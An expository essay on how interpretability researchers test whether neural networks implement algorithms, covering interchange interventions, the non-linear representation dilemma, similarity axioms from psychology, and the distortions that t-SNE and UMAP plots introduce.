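Researchers often illustrate this with a puzzle from animal psychology called hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, then $B_2$, whether the second does, and compares them. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that runs this algorithm. For a first pair $x_1, x_2$, the network computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero when the pair matches,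 and exactly one is positive when it doesn't, so these two hidden values together encode $B_1$.

An interchange intervention tests such a claim by copying a value from one run into another. For example, the base input might be $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, in which both pairs match and the correct output is yes, and the source input $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, in which the first pair doesn't match. In the source run, the two hidden numbers for the first pair are 1 and 0. The researcher copies them into the base run and lets the network finish. With $B_1$ from the source and $B_2$ from the base, the algorithm outputs no. If the network also outputs no, the swap counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps that succeed.

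Trained networks are seldom so tidy. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that swapping individual neurons assumes each variable sits in its own set of neurons, whereas networks often spread a variable over overlapping directions. Researchers therefore first pass the activation through an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some of the new numbers and convert the list back:

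$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with the chosen entries taken from}\ \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

In the small network with directions $e$, $p$ and $b$, a suitable $\phi$ rewrites an activation as its amounts of elephant, pink and ball. It leaves the activation for a plain elephant, $(2, 0, 0)$, unchanged and turns the one for a pink ball, $(0, 1.4, 0.2)$, into $(0, 1, 1)$. Copying the ball's pink entry into the elephant gives $(2, 1, 0)$, which $\phi^{-1}$ turns into $(2, 0.6, 0.8)$, the activation for a pink elephant. If pinkness is a variable the network uses, the network should now behave as it would if its input were "pink elephant".

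Nobody knows the right $\phi$ for a real network, so researchers train one. In distributed alignment search, they pick an algorithm, a layer and the number of entries for each variable. They then adjust $\phi$ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers treat a high IIA on new examples as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The training does not otherwise constrain what the swapped numbers mean.

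### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect $\phi$ almost always exists. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one.
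- Activations are input-injective: no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- Every layer is output-surjective: for each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. In the layer where $B_1$ is to go, each input has its own activation, by injectivity. The first step is to choose $\phi$ so that each entry of the new list identifies the input on its own. For example, the activation for input 17 becomes a list in which each entry is some code for 17. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. Decoding the input from a single entry and running the algorithm on it then gives $B_1$.

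The second step defines $\phi^{-1}$ for the lists that swaps produce. Suppose the base is input 17 and the source is input 42. After the swap, the entry for $B_1$ is a code for 42 and the others are codes for 17. No ordinary run produces such a mixed list, so the first step left $\phi^{-1}$ undefined for it, and the mapmaker can choose its value. The mapmaker works out the algorithm's output when $B_1$ comes from input 42 and everything else comes from input 17. If that output is "no", the mapmaker picks an activation from which the rest of the network also outputs "no", and has $\phi^{-1}$ map the mixed list to it. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such an activation exists. Because networks are continuous, the points close to it give the same output, and there are uncountably many of them. There are only countably many mixed lists, so the mapmaker never has to use an activation twice,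 and $\phi$ stays reversible.

The network contributes very little to this result, because the alignment map contains a table of the algorithm's answers and the network only has to give each answer when it receives the right activation. Newman's point about relations chosen afterwards applies here to a function chosen afterwards.

Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights is input-injective with probability one, ignoring rounding. In ten tests of a small trained network, each on 1,280,000 random inputs, they found no two inputs with the same activation. The assumption that inputs are countable holds for text and digital images, but not for the equality task, whose inputs are real-valued. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every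 token.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had already argued that if we can pair physical states with computational states however we like, it is trivial to find a physical system that implements a given computation. David Chalmers replied that the computation's state must have several parts, each realised by its own part of the system, and that the system's parts must affect one another as the computation's parts do. Causal abstraction imposes similar requirements, and Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it holds even when those requirements are met.

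### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps. They compared the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, with linear maps, which can rotate or reflect the space of activations, and nonlinear maps, implemented as reversible neural networks.

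In their version of hierarchical equality, each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so the pattern disappeared.

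For one algorithm, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. This algorithm only copies the first object to an inner variable and does all the comparing at the end. The theorem covers it too, so the nonlinear maps were probably too small. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training examples from 1,280,000 to 1,000, the map reached over 99% on those 1,000.

They then applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. These networks can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Even so, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA on hierarchical equality.

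The result was more extreme in language models. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads a short text about two people and has to complete it with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then answers with the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models, a family of small open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learn the task, but with nonlinear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% IIA. The two smallest sizes did worse after full training than before it, perhaps because their activations had become crowded into a few directions and were harder for the map to separate.

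Training changed how complex a map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at about step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was almost perfect at every step, including step zero. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, and their scores rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. The equality network showed the same trend. So although the existence of a map is uninformative, we may still learn something about the network from how simple a working map can be.

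### Linear maps and limits on complexity

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on two networks. The task was to decide whether "$a$ and $b$, or $b$ and $c$" is true, where each letter stands for whether a pair of objects matches. One algorithm computes "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$" separately, then joins them with "or". Another computes $b$ and "$a$ or $c$" separately, then joins them with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained the first network to use the first algorithm and the second network to use the second. At the second layer, where training had placed the algorithm's variables, linear maps scored about 100% for the algorithm that each network used. For the other algorithm, they scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. Nonlinear maps scored nearly 100% for both algorithms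 on both networks.

This is good evidence for linear maps if the network encodes the variables linearly, but some networks don't. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, which linear maps miss. The same researchers know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, though they count multidimensional features as linear. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite the circular representation of weekdays as nonlinear. Either way, a researcher who allows only linear maps can't use the results to test whether a model's representations are linear. Linear maps also sometimes got a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

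Linearity is also a weak restriction when there are few points. In a space of thousands of dimensions, seven activations will almost never fit into a five-dimensional slice. As long as they don't, some linear projection places them at the corners of a regular seven-sided figure, in any order the researcher chooses. The activations for eel, anvil and the rest could form a ring in the order of the week, even if the only relation allowed is ordinary nearness on the page. A researcher can guard against this by recording many more activations than there are dimensions, fitting the projection to some of them and testing it on the rest.

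Another proposal is to allow nonlinear maps but limit their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property on its own instead of finding it in the activations. Some compared the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an invented task with arbitrary answers. Others reported accuracy and complexity together, or preferred the probe that gave the shortest description of the data. Sutter and colleagues consider the question unsettled and know of no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity for alignment maps. For the largest Pythia model, limiting the map to one or two layers would have ruled out a perfect match before training but allowed one afterward. But that limit seems right only because we already know that an untrained model can't be running the algorithm.

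### Relations fixed beforehand and tests on new inputs

Naming the relation in advance answered Newman's objection, but not this theorem. In distributed alignment search, researchers fix the algorithm, its variables and the layer before they begin, and a perfect map still exists. They have specified only the relations in the algorithm, which leaves $\phi$ free to define the relations among activations. To rule this out, they would also have to specify beforehand what counts as a relation between activations in the network's own space, such as the distance between them or the vector from one to the other.

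*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness, and the distinction has the same gap. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The second standard is stricter only if the translation $\phi$ from steps to activations is restricted, because with an unrestricted $\phi$ the wrong algorithm's intermediate steps match too.

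Geiger and colleagues replied directly to the theorem. They accept it, and they accept that under their own definition, with no limit on translations, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They keep the definition because a map that meets it would, at least in principle, give its owner real control. The owner could set one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others alone, and know what the network would output. They claim that implementation in this minimal sense need not explain anything.

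They illustrate this with a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and then computes the final answer directly, without comparing the second pair separately. Checking whether the circuit's two inner values agree still recovers $B_2$. But setting $B_1$ to "different" requires fixing the first inner value and also rewriting the second so that it depends only on the second pair. Few people would say that this circuit works by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

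They think a good explanation should predict what a system will do in cases not yet observed, including after more training. For example, a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this helped predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. In one altered version, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, but the price is in a different currency.

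The experiments of Sutter and colleagues support this reply. Their main tests used new sentences for evaluation but the same people's names as in training. When they used different names for training and evaluation, they could no longer find a working map for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map still did fairly well. Changing the names therefore separated the trained network from the random one without any limit on the map's complexity. However, this result covers only one task and one model size. The untrained model had also passed the easier test with new sentences, so what a test on new inputs can show depends on how the researcher makes them new.

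### Correspondences that the system exploits

Philosophers of mind had already concluded that matching structures are too easy to find for a match alone to make one thing represent another. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies their usual remedy of requiring that the system exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this requirement into two conditions and takes examples from the philosopher Nicholas Shea.

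The first condition is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and some assignment of neurons to objects would make the neurons' shades match a relation among the objects. But nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. The second condition is success relevance, which means that the system must do better at its task because the correspondence holds. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might be sensitive to the distances between its states, but the asteroids don't affect how well the frog catches flies.

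For causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on questions about capital cities. They extracted a vector that a language model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", or at least to raise the right city in the model's ranking, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that later layers respond to the offset between two activations, a relation that can be stated without an alignment map.

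Success relevance is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations for place names, then pushed the activations toward or away from the values the probes associated with the true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams objects that the models may be using a different structure, the pattern of which place names occur together in text. The two structures usually agree, so an experimenter would have to alter them separately and compare the effects. One way to do this is to use capitals, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

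Williams adds that the measure of success depends on the model's training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people knew. A model trained only to predict text would still be right to continue with "Warsaw", since that is what people would write. A model also trained on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness would be wrong to give that answer.

These conditions exclude the matches found in untrained networks, which have no successful performance to explain, but they don't automatically exclude a wrong algorithm in a network that solves its task. The nonlinear maps produced interventions that changed the network's answers just as the wrong algorithm predicted, and a careless experimenter could mistake this for causal sensitivity. Requiring causal sensitivity helps only if the experimenter applies the requirement to relations specified in the network's own space, such as the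 offset between two activations.

Jacqueline Harding, one of Geiger's co-authors, had proposed three criteria for part of a system to represent a property in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. In the equality algorithm, $B_2$ meets all three. It tracks whether the second pair matches, and the final answer depends on it. If someone sets it to "different" when the two objects are the same, it misrepresents the pair and makes the final answer wrong.

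Input-injectivity makes the first criterion almost trivial to meet. If every input has its own activation, each activation contains all the information about its input, even in a random network. Williams's two conditions spell out the use criterion for structures. Neither IIA nor exploitation covers misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We could say that it misrepresents that pair. We could also write a second algorithm that includes the exception, which would match the network perfectly and leave no error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require preferring some algorithms, perhaps because they are simpler or predict more, over others that fit better. A researcher who always chose the map with the highest IIA would choose the second algorithm and could never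 find that the network had made a mistake.

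## Tests of whether a map can preserve distances

To rule out correspondences invented after the fact, a researcher has to specify a relation among activations in advance, usually distance. This choice can fail before anyone interprets the map. The relations may not behave like distances, in which case no arrangement of points can represent them. Or they may be valid distances in thousands of dimensions that a two-dimensional map cannot reproduce.

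### What a distance has to satisfy

Psychologists ran into the first problem when they drew maps from people's judgements of similarity. Their method, multidimensional scaling, takes a dissimilarity for each pair of objects and places the objects as points in a space with few dimensions. By Dzhafarov and Colonius's definition, distances between the points should increase with the dissimilarities, and in the stricter "metric" version they should be proportional to them.

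Amos Tversky, one of the four authors of *Foundations of Measurement*, questioned what such maps take for granted. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, lists three axioms that a distance function $\delta$ must satisfy for all objects $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\delta(a,b) \ge \delta(a,a) = 0, \qquad \delta(a,b) = \delta(b,a), \qquad \delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) \ge \delta(a,c).$$

A distance must satisfy three conditions. Minimality means that nothing is closer to an object than the object itself. Symmetry means that the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$. The triangle inequality means that going from $a$ to $c$ through $b$ is never shorter than going straight.

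These axioms are very weak. If we give every pair of different objects a distance of 1, all three hold, and the "map" tells us only which objects are different. Multidimensional scaling therefore needs further conditions, which Beals, Krantz and Tversky analysed in 1968 in much the same way as others had analysed the measurement of rods. Take a set of grey discs that vary in size and shade. Interdimensional additivity requires that the dissimilarity of two discs rise with the sum of a contribution from size and a contribution from shade. Intradimensional subtractivity requires that each contribution depend only on the difference between the discs' positions on that scale. Segmental additivity requires that any two points have others between them, along a path on which distances add up, as the lengths of rods do. With the metric axioms and some technical assumptions, these conditions lead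 to the family of distances

$$\delta(a,b) = \Big(\sum_i |a_i - b_i|^r\Big)^{1/r}, \qquad r \ge 1,$$

where $a_i$ is the position of $a$ on dimension $i$. Ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance has $r = 2$. With $r = 1$ we get the distance a taxi covers on a grid of streets.

Additivity is easy to test. If one pair of dark discs looks more dissimilar than another pair, the same two pairs of sizes should come out in the same order when all the discs are pale. The triangle inequality is much harder to refute. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose people rate these dissimilarities at 1, 1 and 5. The distance from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba is then 2, which violates the inequality because it is less than the direct distance of 5. But if the ratings form only an interval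 scale, we may add a constant to all of them, and adding 3 gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy the inequality.

### Experiments on human judgements

Symmetry was easier to challenge. Tversky chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, and asked 69 students which order they preferred for comparing them. For every pair, most preferred to say that the less prominent country was similar to the more prominent one. For example, 66 students chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. Two more groups of 77 rated how similar the first country in each pair was to the second, with the order reversed between the groups. Average ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first.

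Tversky and Yoav Cohen found the same asymmetry with letters, which suggests that it was not just a habit of speech. They showed 32 people two block letters in quick succession, one of them a fixed standard, and asked whether the two were identical. In some pairs one letter contained the other, as E contains F. People mistook the smaller letter for a larger standard 17.1% of the time, and the larger letter for a smaller standard 12.4% of the time.

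Tversky explained the asymmetry by treating each object as a set of properties instead of a point. If $A$ and $B$ are the properties of $a$ and $b$, then

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A),$$

where $f$ measures how salient a set of properties is. When people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they attend more to $a$, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose two countries share three properties, the obscure one has one of its own and the famous one has five. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the obscure country's similarity to the famous one is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$. The famous country's similarity to the obscure one is $3 - 2.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. Tversky did not want to abandon symmetry altogether, and thought it a useful approximation in many contexts.

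Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, tested the triangle inequality together with segmental additivity, the condition that distances add up along a line. Adding a constant to every distance can make the triangle inequality hold, but it breaks segmental additivity. For example, if steps of 1 and 1 make a total of 2, adding 3 to each distance gives steps of 4 and 4 but a total of 5. The stimuli included house plants and schematic faces, and varied in two separate attributes. Together, the two conditions limit how dissimilar objects that differ in both attributes can be, given how dissimilar objects seem when they differ in only one. People's judgements, classifications and recognition errors all exceeded this limit, so no distance that satisfies both conditions can represent these data.

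Another test counts how many points share the same nearest neighbour. In a plane, ties aside, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, because any two of those others must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from that point. Tversky and Hutchinson (1986) compared a hundred data sets with limits derived from geometry and from randomly scattered points. Most of the perceptual data stayed within the limits, but many of the conceptual data sets did not, especially when they included the name of the category itself, such as "fruit" among the kinds of fruit. Asymmetry alone cannot explain this, because Tversky and Hutchinson averaged the two directions in 39 asymmetric tables, according to Rodgers and Thompson's *Seriation and Multidimensional Scaling*.

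In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman propose counting how often each object is another's nearest neighbour to diagnose when multidimensional scaling is unsuitable. Let $N_i$ be the number of objects whose nearest neighbour is $i$. The average of $N_i$ is always 1, because every object has one nearest neighbour, but the average of $N_i^2$ rises when a few objects are the neighbours of many. With twenty fruits and the word "fruit", suppose "fruit" is nearest to all twenty and "apple" is nearest to "fruit". The average of $N_i^2$ is then $(20^2 + 1^2)/21 \approx 19$, but for points in a plane it cannot exceed 5.

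Word vectors revived the question. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in text. In the standard demonstration, "queen" minus "king" plus "man" gives a vector close to the one for "woman". Under this parallelogram model, the relations in two pairs of words are similar to the extent that the pairs' difference vectors match. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested whether people's judgements of such relations obey the axioms of distance. Participants rated 500 comparisons between two word pairs, shown in one order or the other. The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. For example, participants rated the similarity of the relations in "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" at 4.76 out of 7 when "angry :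 smile" came first, but at 2.36 when "exhausted : run" came first, perhaps because they were then thinking that running makes a person exhausted.

To test the triangle inequality, Chen and colleagues wrote twelve triads like nurse : patient, mother : baby and frog : tadpole. The first two pairs make a good analogy because both are about care, and the last two because both are about offspring. Ratings averaged 5.44 and 5.43 for those two kinds of match, but only 2.99 for matches like nurse : patient with frog : tadpole. Similarities computed from word2vec and GloVe did not show this pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that better vectors would not help, because the problem is using distances at all. That conclusion is fair if similarity has to be a fixed function of two fixed vectors, but it would not apply to a model that let the first pair change how the second is represented.

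The parallelogram may also be a good theory of analogy even where it fails to fit people's judgements. *Parallelograms revisited*, a longer version of the work by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, found that the parallelogram predicted people's most common completions fairly well, while a cruder rule based on the similarity of single words better captured the full spread of answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models. People rated completions from five of the models slightly higher than human ones, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the models' answers fitted the parallelograms better. The advantage vanished when they compared only the most frequent answers, so it came mostly from a long tail of poor human responses. However, they measured these parallelograms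 in GloVe's vectors, and a language model's answers could fit GloVe's geometry even if its own activations don't have that geometry.

### Which distance a network respects

Tversky's experiments concern people's judgments of similarity, so they are not evidence against distances between activations. Ordinary distance between two lists of numbers satisfies all three axioms regardless of what the network does. It is still unclear which of the many possible distances matches the network's computation.

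Suppose that, in the small network with directions $e$ for elephant, $p$ for pink and $b$ for ball, later layers are very sensitive to pink but do not use the ball direction. Starting from a plain elephant, $(2, 0, 0)$, we can add either 0.2 units of pink or 1 unit of ball. Adding the pink moves the activation by 0.2 and changes the output, while adding the ball moves it by 1 and leaves the output the same. A map that preserved distances would show the change that has no effect on the output as five times as large as the one that does.

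Distances between activations can also change while the computation stays the same. Suppose the network next multiplies the activation by a table of weights. We could make the weights that produce the activation's first number ten times larger and the weights that multiply that number ten times smaller. Every output would stay the same, but an elephant and a non-elephant whose activations differ only in that number would be ten times as far apart. So even knowing a network's response to every input would not be enough to determine the distances between its activations.

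Many large transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer, so the layer receives practically the same input from $(2, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $(4, 1.2, 1.6)$, although these are $\sqrt{5}$ apart. This favors comparing angles instead of distances, at least when studying what the next layer does. But length can still matter further on, because the running total that layers add to keeps its original size, and later additions affect a short vector more than a long one.

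A researcher could instead extend the idea of substitutable states by calling two states closer the more similar the model's predictions from them are. But then the axioms are no longer guaranteed to hold. The usual way to compare two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is not symmetric. If the model gives two possible next words 50% each from one state, and 90% and 10% from another, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. Symmetric alternatives exist, but they discard the difference between the two directions, as Tversky and Hutchinson did with their tables. So Tversky's questions do apply to networks when closeness is defined by how similar the predictions are.

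### Four perpendicular directions on a flat page

Suppose the researcher has settled on ordinary distance and wants to draw the result. Take four features that a network represents along mutually perpendicular directions of length one:

$$(1,0,0,0), \quad (0,1,0,0), \quad (0,0,1,0), \quad (0,0,0,1).$$

Any two of these four points differ by 1 in two coordinates, so all six distances are $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, and each feature is equally far from the other three.

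For any four separate points in a plane, the longest of the six distances between them is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the shortest. This is because some three of the points always form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360 degrees, so one of them is at least 90. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360 degrees, so one is at least 120. If three points lie on a line, the angle at the middle one is 180. By Pythagoras, the square of the side opposite such an angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, and hence at least twice the square of the shortest distance.

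A square is the best possible arrangement. Its diagonals are $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as its sides, so two pairs of features appear less related than the other four. There are three ways to choose which pairs go on the diagonals, and no property of the network determines which to use.

The traditional score for such a drawing is Kruskal's stress:

$$\text{Stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}.$$

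Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ on the page. The numbers $\hat d_{ij}$ are as close to those distances as they can be while keeping the order of the original dissimilarities. A stress of zero is a perfect score. If equal dissimilarities must get equal $\hat d_{ij}$, the square has a stress of 0.17, which lies between "fair" and "poor" on Kruskal's rule of thumb. A common version of stress allows equal dissimilarities to get different $\hat d_{ij}$, and the same square then scores zero, so a reader who saw only that score would think the drawing had no distortion.

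The distortion gets much worse with more features. Suppose $n$ equidistant points are drawn on a page, where the shortest distance between any two is $d$ and the longest is $D$. Discs of diameter $d$ centred on the points don't overlap, and together they fit into a shape at most $D + d$ across. The area of that shape is at most that of a circle of diameter $D + d$, so $n d^2 \le (D + d)^2$, and $D/d$ is at least $\sqrt{n} - 1$. For 10,000 perpendicular directions, the longest distance on the page must be at least 99 times the shortest, even though all the distances are equal in the network.

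### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Since a plot can't keep everything, its makers have to decide what matters. One option is to keep neighbourhoods. If $H_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ points nearest to $i$ in the full space, and $L_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ points nearest to it on the page, the recall for that point is

$$\frac{|H_k(i) \cap L_k(i)|}{k},$$

and averaging it over all points measures how well the plot preserves neighbourhoods. It doesn't matter for this score how far apart the neighbours are, or where the rest of the points go.

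Two methods in wide use aim at something like this. In t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), the computer first turns distances in the full space into probabilities that one point would pick another as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user sets a "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the computer adjusts $\sigma_i$ to match. Averaging the two directions for each pair and dividing by the number of points gives symmetric values $p_{ij}$. The positions $y_i$ on the page get similar values,

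$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}},$$

and the computer moves the points around to reduce $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

The t-SNE penalty is large when true neighbours end up far apart, because then $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small. Pairs that are far apart in the full space have a $p_{ij}$ close to zero, so it makes little difference whether the plot puts them ten centimetres apart or twenty. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to each point's surroundings, a tight cluster and a loose one can come out the same size. For the four perpendicular features, all the $p_{ij}$ are equal, so a plot that puts all four points on the same spot is optimal, because the $q_{ij}$ are then equal too and the penalty is zero.

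UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts from a graph that links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with weights for the strength of each link. As *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains, the computer then arranges the points so as to minimise the cross-entropy between this graph and a corresponding one on the page. With $w$ for the weight of a link in the full space and $v$ for its weight on the page, the quantity to minimise is

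$$\sum \left[ w \log \frac{w}{v} + (1 - w) \log \frac{1 - w}{1 - v} \right].$$

The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. If two points have no link, neither part depends on how far apart they were originally.

*qSNE*, which presents a faster version of t-SNE, describes t-SNE and UMAP as very similar and attributes their differences to settings and approximations, though people often credit UMAP with keeping more of the overall layout. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists similar faults in both methods: exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density, and paths between groups where the data has none.

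### The dispute over cell maps

Biologists have argued at length about these plots because single-cell genomics depends on them. A laboratory measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells, and a plot shows the cells as coloured clusters, one for each type. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared such plots with the original data, mostly from mice.

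They first found each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space and on the map, and computed the Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no cells in common. The average distances were consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. They then ranked cell types by their closeness to one another on the map, and these rankings correlated with those in the full space at 0.4 or less.

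In one set of mouse embryo data, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells that were, like the four features, about equally far apart. The distances within a group were either all small or all large, but on the map the two kinds of group looked the same. Mapping increased the ratio of the longest to the shortest distance by a factor of 4 to 200, both within equidistant groups and among nearest neighbours. Using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem on projections, they calculate that preserving all the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This figure is for arbitrary data, and cells that lay on a flat sheet would need only two.

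Some plots would lead a biologist to the opposite conclusion from the one the full space supports. One method of merging two batches of cells mixed them well in the full space, but they looked separate in the plot. Another method left the batches partly unmixed in the full space, though the plot showed them as well mixed. Changing the number-of-neighbours setting also made populations appear or disappear.

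Picasso is a neural network that fits data into any outline the user chooses while trying to preserve distances. In one demonstration, it arranged cells in the shape of an elephant. The distances between cell types in the elephant correlated with those in the full data about as well as they did in t-SNE and UMAP maps, and the spread within each type correlated better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. Both scores in that comparison measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP were never designed to preserve. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the two directions in which they vary most, scored best, but cell types overlapped in its plots.

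Lause and colleagues added four scores for neighbourhoods and classes. Recall of each cell's ten nearest neighbours was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 5% for PCA and the elephant-shaped map. They also measured how often a cell's type matched that of its neighbours on the map, which was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for the other two. Because the cell types had come from clustering, this test risked being circular, so they also simulated a dataset with known classes. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes.

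The elephant therefore doesn't show that the plots are arbitrary, but most of the distortion remains. Recall was below 40% for every method, so more than six of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the page were typically not among its ten nearest in the data. They were nearby cells of the right type. Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and shouldn't be used for quantitative analysis. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full space. Chari and Pachter think the plots do harm even when used to form hypotheses.

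Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours in a two-dimensional plot predicted its type less well than its neighbours in higher dimensions did. Lause and colleagues found that neighbours in the plot did as well or better, and suspect that distances in the full space are too noisy to be worth preserving. The two teams used partly different data and different numbers of neighbours, 50 and 10. Lause and colleagues' suspicion matters for networks too, because a plot that departs from raw distances might in principle be closer to what the network responds to, though this would need independent evidence.

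### Plots of latents

An SAE's decoder directions usually have length one, so the distance between two of them, $u$ and $v$, is $\sqrt{2 - 2\,u \cdot v}$. This distance is 1.41 for perpendicular directions, 1.34 for a dot product of 0.1, and 1.48 for a dot product of −0.1. If most pairs of latents are almost perpendicular, as the superposition hypothesis would suggest, most distances are nearly equal, and a two-dimensional map is worst at preserving distances of this kind. The plotting method then mostly determines the gaps between clusters of latents and the order of the clusters.

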